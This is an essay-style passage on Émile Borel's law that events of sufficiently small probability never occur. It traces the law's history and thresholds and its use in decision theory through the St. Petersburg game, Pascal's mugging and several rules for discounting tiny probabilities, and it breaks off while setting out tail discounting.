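# Borel's single law of chance and the discounting of tiny probabilities

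## What Borel's law says and where his thresholds come from

Borel's law is the principle that events of sufficiently small probability never occur. The French mathematician Émile Borel (1871–1956), one of the founders of measure theory and modern probability, named it the single law of chance in 1943. He set the threshold at one in a million for the affairs of a single person, and far lower for the Earth and for the universe. Philosophers now debate a related rule, probability discounting, under which a person treats tiny probabilities as zero when making decisions. Its chief attraction is that it prevents a minute chance of an enormous payoff from determining the decision. How much support Borel gives to this rule depends on what he claimed and how he arrived at his numbers.

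### The wording and its history

The best-known English wording of Borel's law comes from the translation of his book *Les probabilités et la vie* (1943). The quotation page *Félix E Borel* (2019) quotes him as writing that events with a sufficiently small probability "never occur", or "at least we must act ..."

That sentence contains a claim about the world and a claim about conduct. Someone can accept the claim about conduct and reject the other, since it may be sensible to ignore a real possibility. Borel's "or at least" allows for this position.

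He had held both claims long before he named the law. In 1906 he was willing to call a result of the probability calculus "objective" once its probability was practically equivalent to certainty (*Borel, Émile*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). In his popular book *Le Hasard* (1914), he wrote that the purpose of probability theory is to predict some events with a certainty that is "humanly absolute as it were" (quoted in Bru, Bru and Chung, 2009, *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale*).

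The typing monkeys appear in a lecture that Borel wrote for the 1928 International Congress of Mathematicians at Bologna and printed as *Le calcul des probabilités et les sciences exactes* (1929). He took his main example from the physicist James Jeans. Nobody can prove, as Euclid proved theorems, that a pan of water on a fire will boil and not freeze. Freezing is only extremely improbable, because the molecules would have to move in a very special way. To show how improbable it is, Borel imagined millions of monkeys hitting the keys of as many typewriters at random and reproducing every book in every library in the world. He granted that this is not impossible in the absolute sense. But he already made both of his claims here, fifteen years before the famous sentence. He said that mathematicians must "act as if" probabilities so close to one were certainty, and he closed by telling his audience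 to bear in mind that water on a fire never turns into ice.

Borel's names for the law came later. According to Shafer and Vovk (2003) in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history of the foundations of probability, he called it "the fundamental law of chance" in a book of 1941, then *la loi unique du hasard* (the single or only law of chance) on the first page of the 1943 book and again in the 1948 edition of *Le Hasard*. The word "only" marks a change. Shafer and Vovk find it hard to make out in Borel's earlier writings the thesis that neglecting small probabilities is the *only* way to connect probability theory with experience, but he stated it plainly in the 1940s.

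### What the law was for

As mathematics, probability theory only derives probabilities from other probabilities. If a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times, for example, the probability that the share of heads will fall outside the range from 48 to 52 per cent is only about 1 in 16,000. We need a further principle to go from saying that the share will very probably fall within that range to saying that it will, and Borel's law is a candidate.

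Defining probability as long-run frequency does not remove the need for such a principle. The law of large numbers links probability to frequency, but only with high probability. A long series of fair coin tosses, for example, will very probably contain about half heads. Anyone who explains that high probability as the frequency with which long series behave this way must apply the theorem again, to series of series, and the result again holds only with high probability. *Collapse of the many-worlds interpretation* (2021), a paper on the foundations of quantum physics, treats Borel's principle as the way to stop this regress, by declaring at some point that the atypical event does not happen in the actual world.

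Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first version of the theorem, took this step himself. In a book published in 1713, he called an event "morally certain" if its probability falls imperceptibly short of full certainty, and "morally impossible" if its probability is no greater than that shortfall. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) recounts that Bernoulli wished some authority would fix limits for moral certainty. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon set the limit at a probability of 9,999 in 10,000, and reserved physical certainty for much higher probabilities, such as that of the sun rising. By Buffon's standard the coin-tosser above may be morally certain of the result, but he would need about 15,000 tosses to meet Borel's standard of one in a million.

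The mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot went further in 1843. He argued that a heavy cone could in principle stand balanced on its tip, but that the probability is infinitely small and the event is therefore physically impossible. According to Shafer and Vovk, he seems to have been the first to assert that probability theory gains empirical meaning *only* by ruling such events out. The idea is therefore called "Cournot's principle", a name that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proposed in 1949 and Borel never used. The name gives Cournot a little too much credit, since *La valeur objective du calcul des probabilités selon Cournot* (1994) distinguishes his own principle of physical impossibility from the principle of negligible probabilities that twentieth-century writers attached to his name.

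Cournot's principle has a strong and a weak form. The strong form says that an event of very small probability, specified in advance, will not happen on a single trial. The weak form says only that such an event will happen rarely if the trial is repeated many times. Combined with the law of large numbers, the strong form implies that the share of heads in a particular long series of fair coin tosses will be close to one half, while the weak form implies only that it usually will be. A statistician who estimates a probability from one body of data therefore relies on the strong form. So does a scientist who rejects a hypothesis because it gave a tiny probability to something she named in advance and then observed. Borel held the strong form, as did his compatriot Paul Lévy and the Russian Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms became the standard basis of probability theory.

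### The three thresholds

Borel admitted that "sufficiently small" is imprecise. Some cases leave no doubt, such as a typist who knows no German producing the complete works of Goethe by hitting keys at random. He saw a wide middle ground between such cases and events that are merely very unlikely, and he thought that the certainty required in science differs from the certainty that is enough for daily life. In 1939 he settled on three thresholds. The last column of the table gives, for each threshold, the shortest run of heads with a fair coin whose probability falls below it.

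| Scale | Negligible probability | Occasions behind the figure | Run of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10⁻⁶ | one person, one everyday risk | 20 |
| Terrestrial | 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁹ people | 50 |
| Cosmic | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁹ stars, 10²⁰ observations | 167 |

John Stockwell summarised Borel's reasoning for each threshold in an article for the Talk.Origins Archive, a website on the evolution controversy. The creationist blog post *Can Emil Borel's "Single Law of Chance" be used in the Origins debate?* (2014) reproduces his summary. For the human scale, Borel started from traffic deaths in Paris before the Second World War, about one per million inhabitants. Stockwell names no period, but the figure is plausible only as a risk per day. Parisians did not stay indoors because of this risk, so people do in fact neglect a risk of one in a million.

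For the terrestrial scale, Borel divided the human threshold of 10⁻⁶ by the number of people on Earth, which he rounded to a billion. If an event has probability *p* on each of *N* occasions, the probability that it happens at least once is at most *N* × *p*. An event with probability 10⁻¹⁵ for each of 10⁹ people therefore has a probability of at most 10⁻⁶ of happening to anyone, which is the human threshold applied to mankind as a whole.

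The cosmic figure has a looser basis. Borel wanted to know how sure one can be of physical laws such as those of Newtonian mechanics or the propagation of light. He multiplied the number of observable stars, 10⁹, by the number of observations people could make of them, 10²⁰, and got 10²⁹ occasions. Dividing one in a million by that number would have given a threshold of 10⁻³⁵. He chose 10⁻⁵⁰, which is smaller by a factor of a million billion. It is a round number with a very wide margin rather than a constant of nature. Nine years earlier, in a 1930 note on "universally negligible" probabilities, he had set the limit at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. He wrote that probabilities below it "must be treated as rigorously equal to zero" in every question about our universe, in Fabrice Pautot's translation, posted on the forum PhysicsOverflow in 2017. The two cosmic limits differ by 950 orders of magnitude, but it is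 hard to think of a practical question whose answer depends on which one is used.

All three thresholds therefore depend on a count of occasions, and the human one shows how much the count matters. A risk of one in a million per day adds up to about 3 per cent over a life of eighty years. In a city of several million people, someone dies from such a risk nearly every day, and Borel took his figure from recorded deaths. At the human scale, then, the claim that such events never occur is false for a whole population. The claim about conduct still holds there, so a Parisian with an errand to run may act as if he will not have a fatal accident that day. "Never occur" becomes believable as a statement about events only at the cosmic scale, where the threshold is so low that an event would remain very unlikely even over all the occasions anyone could list.

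### The shuffled pack

A shuffled pack of cards seems to refute the law even at Borel's cosmic threshold. Fifty-two cards can lie in 52! orders, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 52, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁷. After a thorough shuffle, each order has the same probability, about 10⁻⁶⁸, which is far below the threshold. Yet every shuffle leaves the cards in one of these orders, so every shuffle produces an event that, under the law, should never occur.

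The problem is general, and *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009), another paper on the foundations of physics, illustrates it with a literal rule that no event below some small probability happens. In a long enough series of coin tosses, every complete sequence of results has a probability below the limit, so the rule would exclude every possible outcome. The paper repairs the rule by applying it only to a single event identified before the trial, a condition already contained in the strong form of Cournot's principle.

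Shuffling cards illustrates why this helps. Suppose someone writes down an order and then shuffles the pack. The probability that the shuffle matches the paper is 10⁻⁶⁸, and it will not match. Even if a billion people had each shuffled once a second since the Big Bang, the probability that any of them had hit the written order would be below 10⁻⁴¹. If the person instead shuffles first and then writes down the resulting order, the paper is bound to match the pack. That particular order also had a probability of 10⁻⁶⁸, but nobody had predicted it. The limit to a single event matters too, because a person who could list half of all the orders in advance would be right half the time. An order can be singled out without being written down. Everybody knows beforehand the order in which the factory packs the cards, for example, and a player who found it after an honest-looking shuffle would rightly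 suspect the dealer.

With this condition in place, the law is a rule about prediction. Thomas Robson, writing in the National Center for Science Education's *Creationism and Pseudomathematics* (2000), suggests that Borel's point is better put as saying that no one can rationally predict that such an event will ever occur. Robson was answering a popular misreading by creationist authors, who cite "Borel's law" as a theorem that anything less probable than 1 in 10⁵⁰ is impossible, and conclude that life cannot have arisen without a designer. His counterexample is a computer that prints 100 random digits. Each possible output has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If that meant zero, the probabilities of all the outputs would add up to zero, but they must add up to one.

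Borel declined to apply his law to the origin of life. He wrote that the probability was too complex for anyone to estimate even its order of magnitude, and that evolution involves properties of living matter that prevent us from treating it as a sequence of random draws. He drew a comparison with the growth of crystals, which nobody would treat as a chance arrangement of molecules.

William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, later proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. According to the creationist periodical Acts and Facts, he multiplied 10⁸⁰ elementary particles by 10⁴⁵ possible events per second and by 10²⁵ seconds, a generous allowance for the age of the universe. This is Borel's method of counting occasions on a larger scale, and there is little wrong with the count. The mistake is to compare the limit with the chance that a complex organism would assemble itself in a single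 random draw. That calculation leaves out natural selection, which keeps small improvements and builds on them.

### Two objections from philosophers of probability

In 1886, before Borel wrote on the subject, the German philosopher Johannes von Kries had attacked the idea that very improbable events are impossible. He argued that such events can still happen, and he traced the mistake to the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who had held that a run of a hundred heads is physically impossible. Von Kries accepted Bernoulli's theorem as mathematics, but he thought it showed only that a large gap between frequency and probability is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes, and not what will actually happen. His view prevailed in Germany, where Emanuel Czuber listed the defenders of moral certainty in his influential 1903 textbook and declared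 them all wrong.

Shafer and Vovk consider this something of a quibble, since both sides go on to behave as if the event will not happen. That is fair about conduct, but von Kries has the stronger case about the events themselves. Borel conceded in his own lecture that the monkeys' feat is not strictly impossible, so "never" can only be shorthand for "so rarely that no one will ever see it". However, Cournot and Borel wanted a definite prediction that experience could contradict, and von Kries's position does not provide one. No observation can contradict a theory that rules nothing out and only ranks outcomes as more or less unlikely, so von Kries had to look for another link between probability and the world. He proposed a set of conditions under which cases count as objectively equally likely, but the proposal did not last because no one knew how to use it.

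Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who defined probability as a person's degree of belief, objected from the opposite side. He mocked "the so-called principle of Cournot" in several languages, but in a 1951 note he agreed that one should act as if a very improbable event will not happen. He considered this advice a tautology rather than a discovery about the world, because calling an event extremely improbable already means that one would bet almost nothing on it. He therefore saw no need for a principle to connect mathematics to reality.

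His argument works well for ordinary stakes but fails when the stakes are large enough. A person who believes something to degree 10⁻¹⁵, and who bets in proportion to her beliefs, will pay almost nothing for a chance at a thousand dollars. If she values every dollar equally, she will pay up to 100,000 dollars for a chance at 10²⁰ dollars. Her degree of belief is the same in both cases, but in the second she is not acting as if the event were impossible. De Finetti's definition therefore supports neglecting a small probability only while the prize is modest, whereas Borel wrote "in all circumstances".

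### Expected value, Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The betting rule in that example is the standard one in decision theory. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays 1,000 dollars with probability 1/500, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 2 dollars, so someone who maximizes expected value will buy it for one dollar. The rule has no threshold, so halving the probability and doubling the prize leaves the option's value unchanged. Borel knew of the trouble this can cause from the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing bet that has an infinite expected value but that nobody would pay much to play.

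Pascal's mugging is a case built to exploit this. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return a reward so large that handing it over maximizes expected value even if he is very unlikely to be honest. Suppose the wallet holds 10 dollars, he promises a benefit worth 10²⁰ dollars, and you put the chance that he will deliver at 10⁻¹⁵. The expected gain is 100,000 dollars, so maximizing expected value requires you to hand over the wallet. You could lower the probability a thousandfold because so extravagant a promise deserves even less trust, but he could then raise the promise a millionfold. Unless your probability falls at least as fast as his promise grows, he can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet maximize expected value.

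Fanaticism is the thesis that any sure good, however large, is worse than a gamble on a large enough good, however small the chance of winning. Philosophers use the word as a technical term, and some defend the thesis. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how valuable a good can be. A gamble that yields a good of value *V* with probability *p* above zero, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of *p* × *V*. This exceeds the value *v* of a sure good whenever *V* is larger than *v*/*p*. If the sure good is a million lives saved and *p* is 10⁻⁵⁰, the gamble has the higher expected value when the prize is more than 10⁵⁶ lives saved. If *p* counts as zero, the gamble's expected value is zero for every finite *V*, so no finite prize is large enough.

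## From a law about events to a rule for decisions

Borel's law concerns what to expect. A rule for decisions must also account for how bad it would be to be wrong, which doesn't matter to a prediction.

Suppose a family owns a house worth 300,000 dollars that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of burning down this year. By Buffon's standard, they may be morally certain that it will not. The chance on any given day is about 1 in 7 million, which is also below Borel's human threshold. If someone asks whether the house will still be standing next year, "yes" is the right answer. Yet the family may sensibly pay 20 dollars for a policy that covers the loss. Their expected loss is 15 dollars, and they pay the other 5 for protection from ruin. If they set the probability of a fire to zero, the policy becomes worthless and they should cancel it.

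So a person can be practically certain that an event will not happen and still have good reason to prepare for it. Leaving the event out of the calculation is justified only if no stake, however large, can make up for so small a probability. Borel assumes this when he writes "in all circumstances". The earliest argument for it arose from a puzzle about a game, two centuries before him.

### The St. Petersburg game

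Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The probability of this is 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible outcome adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Anyone who maximizes expected value should therefore pay any finite sum to play the game once. But the player wins 4 dollars or less three times out of four. A player who pays a million dollars has about one chance in 524,000 of getting the money back.

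Nicolaus Bernoulli, Jacob's nephew, invented the game in 1713. *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013) contains his letters about it in English. In his version the player rolls a die until a six appears, and the prize doubles with every roll. In February 1714 he calculated the game's value in two ways, getting minus a quarter of a coin from a shortcut equation and a sum without limit from the infinite series. He was sure that anyone who paid such a price would lose, because it is "morally impossible" that the six should never come. He concluded that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they contribute a very great expectation. For the same reason, he thought that a ticket in a lottery with very many tickets and only one or two great prizes is worth less than its proportional share of the prize money.

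In 1728 the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin, with prizes half as large as those above, and offered a rival solution. He said that beyond 2²⁴ coins, about 17 million, more money would give him no more pleasure. With the prizes capped at that level, the game is worth 13 coins. Bernoulli replied that sensible people refuse to pay 20 coins because they regard the large prizes as impossible and the loss as certain, not for the reason Cramer gave.

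He admitted, however, that he could not find the point at which a probability becomes null, since there is no reason to stop at 1/100 rather than 1/99. Instead, he worked backwards from a man's refusal to pay 20 coins to play. Such a man treats every prize above 20 as impossible, so he must be ignoring probabilities below 1/32, and the game is then worth 2½ coins to him. This calculation infers the threshold from the refusal that the threshold ought to explain, so it cannot show that the refusal is reasonable. Cramer objected that he could at least ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him, but could never settle where a probability becomes zero.

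Buffon and Borel later supplied the missing numerical thresholds. The simplest way to use them is naive discounting, which drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. Each remaining outcome adds one dollar to the value of the game, so the value in dollars is the number of remaining outcomes. The results of naive discounting depend on how finely one divides the outcomes.

| Threshold | Largest prize counted (dollars) | Value of the game (dollars) |
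|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 8,192 | 13 |
| 10⁻⁶ (Borel, human) | 524,288 | 19 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ (Borel, terrestrial) | about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 49 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ (Borel, cosmic) | about 9.4 × 10⁴⁹ | 166 |

The value rises very slowly as the threshold falls, by about 3.3 dollars for every factor of ten. Even Borel's 1930 limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ gives only 3,321 dollars. Any threshold makes the value finite, but not every threshold gives a sensible price. With Cramer's smaller prizes the values are half as large, so the terrestrial threshold gives 24½ coins and the cosmic one 83. Both are more than the 20 coins that Bernoulli and Cramer thought nobody of good sense would pay.

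Real players seem to ignore much larger probabilities than Borel did. In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, the economist Tibor Neugebauer asked people what they would pay for versions of the game with different maximum lengths. Their offers stopped rising once a version allowed more than six tails in a row, and he concluded that they neglected outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. In two further studies, the offers stopped rising at about 1 in 16. The maximum prizes at those points were small, so the diminishing value of extra money probably doesn't explain the result. These findings support Bernoulli's account of why people refuse the game, but they don't show that ignoring such probabilities is wise, since a family that ignored every risk below 1 in 64 would buy almost no insurance.

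### Borel's two reasons for cutting the game short

Borel discussed the game in 1939, in the last part of his treatise on probability, with prizes of 2ⁿ francs. He remarked that no one would stake a thousand francs on it. According to Bru and colleagues, he excluded both cases of extremely small probability and gains too large for anyone to pay. The two exclusions have different grounds and shorten the game at different points.

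Suppose the banker owns a billion francs and hands over everything he has when he owes more. The game is then worth about 31 francs, even without discounting any probability. The banker's fortune begins to limit the payment at the thirtieth toss, which the game reaches with a probability of about 1 in 500 million. That probability is far above Borel's terrestrial threshold and even further above his cosmic one. With an ordinary banker, therefore, the limit on payment takes effect long before either threshold does.

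Borel's later remarks on the game also rely on the limit to what players can pay. In 1950 he wrote that the later terms of the series have no value because they stand for the "absolutely illusory expectation" of a sum nobody could pay. Shortly before his death he began a history of energy, parts of which appeared in 1958. In it he compared the game to a physics problem that Max Planck had solved with his quantum hypothesis, with the players' total fortune corresponding to the total energy available. So although Borel is the obvious person to cite in support of probability discounting, his treatment of its most famous example relies mostly on the bank's limited funds.

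The appeal to the bank's limited funds also has a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's point that if the player gives any probability above zero to the bank being able to pay whatever it owes, the expected value is infinite again. To keep it finite, the player must either be completely certain that the bank has a limit or ignore the small chance that it has none, which is also probability discounting. Nor does a limit on the bank's money apply to other kinds of prizes, such as the extra years of happy life that a mugger promises to provide by magic.

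Borel was most interested in a related betting system. A player bets on tails in a series of fair tosses, staking 2 francs, then 6, then 16, and in general (*n* + 1) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ francs on toss *n*, and stops at the first win. If the win comes on toss *n*, the player is 2ⁿ francs ahead, as in the St. Petersburg game, but has paid no entry fee. Borel showed that the system is fair whenever the players fix a maximum number of tosses in advance, because the small chance of losing every toss carries a loss large enough to cancel all the possible gains.

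This result is a problem for naive discounting. With a maximum of 20 tosses, the chance of losing them all is 2⁻²⁰, just under one in a million, and the loss is about 21 million francs. A player who applies Borel's human threshold ignores this outcome, along with the equally improbable win on the twentieth toss, and values the system at 19 francs, although its true expected value is zero. The threshold gave the St. Petersburg game a sensible price, but here it excludes a ruinous risk, as it did for the uninsured house.

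### Smith's permission to ignore

The modern defence begins with a harder case, the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004. The player again tosses a coin until it lands heads, but gains and losses alternate. The player wins 2 dollars if heads comes on the first toss, loses 2 if it comes on the second, wins 8/3 if it comes on the third, and so on. Multiplied by their probabilities, the payoffs form the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, and adding its terms in a different order can give any total. The game therefore has no expected value. The Altadena game pays one dollar more in every case, so it is plainly better, but maximizing expected value cannot rank it higher, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains.

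Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014) solves the problem by truncation in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*. If the player drops outcomes with a probability below 10⁻⁶, for example, 19 terms remain. The Pasadena game is then worth about $0.72 and the Altadena game about $1.72, so the Altadena game correctly ranks higher.

Smith calls the principle behind this method "Rationally Negligible Probabilities". He argues from the premise that decision-making is a practical activity and that practical activities have finite tolerances. Nobody can cut a plank to exactly two metres, and an instruction to cut one to that length does not require it. Likewise, Smith holds, the norms of rational choice cannot require a person to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. For any gamble in any decision, there must be some probability above zero such that she may ignore any less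 likely outcome and still decide fully rationally.

This principle differs from Borel's law in two ways. First, the threshold may vary with the decision, as a carpenter and a watchmaker work to different tolerances, so Smith needs no universal number. Second, he permits people to ignore probabilities below the threshold but doesn't require them to. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, stresses that a person who counts these probabilities makes no mistake either. One player may rationally value the St. Petersburg game at 19 dollars and another at 49.

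The premise about tolerances is plausible, but it does not clearly yield a threshold for probabilities. A millimetre's error in a plank is tolerable because it hardly affects the result. Similarly, a tolerance in decisions would cover outcomes that hardly affect an option's value, but an outcome's effect on that value depends on the stake as well as the probability. An outcome with probability 10⁻²⁰ and a value of 10³⁰ dollars contributes ten billion dollars to the expected value. Discarding it as a rounding error presupposes that a small enough probability justifies ignoring an outcome, however much it adds to the expected value. Yoaav Isaacs raised a different objection in 2016, arguing that people who ignore small probabilities will run enormous risks for trivial rewards.

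### Monton's requirement

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton takes the stronger position that people *should* discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utility of the outcome (how much it is worth to the person choosing). He calls the rule Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli. He argues that in situations like the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, people who maximize expected utility will, with high probability, needlessly end up poor and on death's door.

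An example from the online essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows how this can happen. The devil visits a woman with one year left to live and offers her ten happy years with probability 0.999, and otherwise immediate death. He then keeps offering her ten times as many years for another small cut in the probability. If she values every year equally, she accepts each trade, because it multiplies her expected years by almost ten. After 50,000 trades, her chance of surviving is less than 1 in 10²¹. Had she stopped after ten, she would have had a 99 per cent chance of ten billion years.

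The usual reply is that maximizing expected value works best in the long run, because the average result over many gambles will very probably be close to the expected value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, answers that this depends on which gambles a person meets. She imagines an offer, repeated 20 million times, of a tiny chance of paradise in return for fifty years of torment for everyone on Earth. The chance of ever winning is so small that refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy, even over a billion years. If the long-run argument supports whatever policy will almost certainly turn out best, it supports refusing here. This step from what will almost certainly turn out best to what one should do is close to the claim about conduct in Borel's law.

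Monton has therefore found a weakness in the standard defence of expected utility, but it is less clear that his own rule fixes it. He treats the threshold as partly a personal matter and puts his own at about one in two quadrillion. If the dying woman adopts that threshold and maximizes expected utility above it, she will turn the devil away only after about 35,000 trades, when her chance of survival is barely above the threshold. She will almost certainly die at once, just as the pure maximizer does.

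A much higher threshold would protect her, but the family would then ignore the risk of fire and go without insurance. Over sixty years an uninsured family has a 99.7 per cent chance of having no fire and finishing 1,200 dollars better off. If they should decide by what will almost certainly happen in a single life, they should never insure. No single threshold both protects the woman and justifies the family's insurance. Monton's argument works best against single offers with extremely small probabilities, such as the mugger's.

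### The mugger at different thresholds

Suppose you think the mugger will keep his word with probability 10⁻²⁰, and he wants the 10 dollars in your wallet. Without discounting, you should pay as soon as he promises a benefit worth more than 10²¹ dollars. Monton's own threshold is 50,000 times higher than 10⁻²⁰, so under his rule you must refuse whatever the mugger promises. Smith's principle permits you to refuse if the threshold for this decision is above 10⁻²⁰, but it does not forbid paying.

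Borel's terrestrial threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ also rules out paying the mugger, but under his cosmic threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰, a maximizer must hand over the wallet once the promise is large enough. In the St. Petersburg game, the same change of scale only raised the price from 49 dollars to 166. Here it determines whether the maximizer pays at all.

Borel's method of counting occasions implies that we should ignore the mugger's promise, since a single meeting in the street is one occasion. The terrestrial threshold would be low enough to justify this even if a mugger approached everyone alive. But the number of occasions bears on whether such a promise will ever come true, and Borel gave no reason why it should also limit how much a promised benefit can count in a choice. The threshold is also hard to apply, because it falls between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁶, and few people could say which of those probabilities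 they give a stranger's wild promise.

Capping utility, as Cramer did, limits the value of the prize and leaves its probability unchanged. If no benefit can be worth more to you than a trillion times the contents of your wallet, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of any benefit is worth at most a hundred-millionth of those contents, so you can refuse the mugger without treating his honesty as impossible. But close to the cap, saving even a billion more lives would add almost nothing to the value of an outcome.

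## Which small probabilities may be ignored

Naive discounting gives the St. Petersburg game a finite price but fails on a much simpler game. A lottery has ten million tickets, numbered from 1 to 10,000,000. You draw one at random and win its number in dollars. The average prize is about 5 million dollars, and you have a 99 per cent chance of winning more than 100,000. Yet each prize has a probability of only 10⁻⁷, a tenth of Borel's human threshold, so a rule that ignores every outcome below that threshold ignores every prize in the lottery.

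### Dropping improbable outcomes

Kosonen's exact definition adds one step. After dropping the improbable outcomes, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and then take the expected value:

value = (sum of *p* × *v* over the outcomes kept) ÷ (sum of *p* over the outcomes kept)

At Borel's human threshold, the rescaling adds less than a hundredth of a cent in the St. Petersburg game. In the ticket lottery, however, both sums are zero, so the formula is undefined.

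Such lotteries are not rare, because a person can turn almost any prospect into one by describing it in more detail, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose the devil offers you an even chance of ten happy years. If "ten happy years" is one outcome, its probability is one half and the offer is attractive. But if each way of spending those years is a separate outcome, none of them reaches the threshold and the offer looks worthless.

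Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same whenever the person values them equally. This merges many of the ways of spending ten happy years, but not the ten million prizes, since each is worth a different amount. One could lower the threshold until some of the lottery prizes are no longer ignored. But even that fails for a dart thrown at a board where every point has a slightly different prize, because the dart may have zero probability of hitting any particular point, so no threshold is low enough.

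The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping neighbouring outcomes before applying the threshold. Bands of 100 tickets have a probability of 10⁻⁵ each, and the lottery is again worth about 5 million dollars. But the answer can then depend on the choice of bands. In the St. Petersburg game, all the prizes above 524,288 dollars have a combined probability of about 1 in 524,000, which is above Borel's human threshold. Someone who puts them in one band must count them all, which makes the value of the game infinite again.

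Naive discounting also violates dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Suppose one gift is 10 dollars, and another is 10 dollars plus a free ticket with a 1 in 2 million chance of winning a million dollars. The second gift is better by dominance, but discounting at Borel's human threshold values both at exactly 10 dollars.

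Monton would add dominance as a separate rule to settle such cases. Beckstead and Thomas object that this does not help when one option almost dominates another. For example, a second ten-million-ticket lottery might pay twice the number on the ticket, except that ticket 1 pays nothing. It pays more than the first on every ticket but one, so dominance does not apply, and naive discounting leaves no prizes to compare.

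### Using ignored outcomes to break ties

Lexical discounting is a more general repair. It ranks options by their discounted value and breaks ties by their full expected value. The gift with the free ticket now ranks higher. But Kosonen shows that the repair fails in a slightly more complicated case. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and she sets the threshold at an unrealistic 3 per cent to keep the arithmetic simple.

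| Number | Probability | Original gamble | Improved gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 49% | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | 1% | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 52–100 | 49% | $0 | $0 |

The gambles differ only at number 50, where the improved one pays 90 dollars more. In both, the 100-dollar prize is improbable enough to be ignored. The original gamble then has a 50 per cent chance of 10 dollars, which after rescaling is worth 0.50 ÷ 0.99 × 10, or about $5.05. The improved gamble has only a 49 per cent chance of 10 dollars and is worth 0.49 ÷ 0.98 × 10, or $5.00. The original therefore ranks higher, and the tie-break does not apply.

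The problem arises because raising a prize can change it from an amount that counts to one that doesn't. Rescaling doesn't cause this, since without it the values would be $5.00 and $4.90.

### Dropping improbable states

State discounting avoids this by applying the threshold to states of the world. A state is a set of cases in which each option under comparison has one fixed result. In the table, numbers 50 and 51 are separate states, each with a probability of 1 per cent. A state discounter ignores these two states when evaluating either gamble, finds that the gambles tie at 5 dollars, and breaks the tie by full expected value, correctly picking the improved gamble.

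Describing states raises the same problem as describing outcomes, because a state described in enough detail is always improbable. The natural answer is to merge cases that make no difference to the options being compared, but then the states change with the options. As a result, a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kosonen's example again uses a number from 1 to 100, with a threshold of 2 per cent.

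| Number | Jackpot | Cash | Consolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3–100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When the person compares Jackpot with Cash, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state, because each option pays the same on 1 as on 2. That state has a probability of 2 per cent, which is just enough to count, so Jackpot is worth 20 dollars and beats Cash. When she compares Cash with Consolation, number 1 is a state by itself and is too improbable to count. On every other number Cash pays 10 dollars and Consolation pays 1, so Cash wins. When she compares Consolation with Jackpot, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and neither counts. On the other 98 numbers Consolation pays a dollar and Jackpot pays nothing, so Consolation wins. Whichever option she holds, she prefers another one.

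She could instead use a single division of the states for all the options. With all three available, she ignores numbers 1 and 2 and takes Cash. If someone then withdraws Consolation, which she was not going to choose, she switches to Jackpot. Alternatively, she could compare each option separately with receiving nothing. That removes the circle but restores the earlier mistake of valuing the original gamble at $5.05 and the improved one at $5.00.

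The first two ways of dividing states have a further defect. Kosonen runs the original and improved gambles on two separate coins, each of which pays 100 dollars if it lands on its edge. Both methods ignore every state in which either coin lands on its edge, because each is too improbable, and so they rank the original gamble higher by the same five cents. But the improved gamble has the same 51 per cent chance as the original of paying at least 10 dollars, and twice the chance of paying 100. It is therefore better by stochastic dominance, which compares the odds of reaching each level of prize. The ranking of two lotteries with fixed odds should not depend on whether one machine or two coins decide them.

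### Cutting both ends

Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, considers a different limit for lotteries with many improbable outcomes, under which one ignores outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. With ten million tickets and Borel's human threshold, one could ignore ten tickets. But the rule must also specify which ten, and the choice matters a great deal if one ticket carries a mugger's prize.

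Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas formulated, makes the choice by taking outcomes from both extremes. In Kosonen's version the procedure is:

1. Arrange the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Starting from the worst, remove outcomes until the probability removed equals the threshold. If the last outcome is too probable to remove whole, remove only part of its probability.
3. Do the same from the best outcome downwards.
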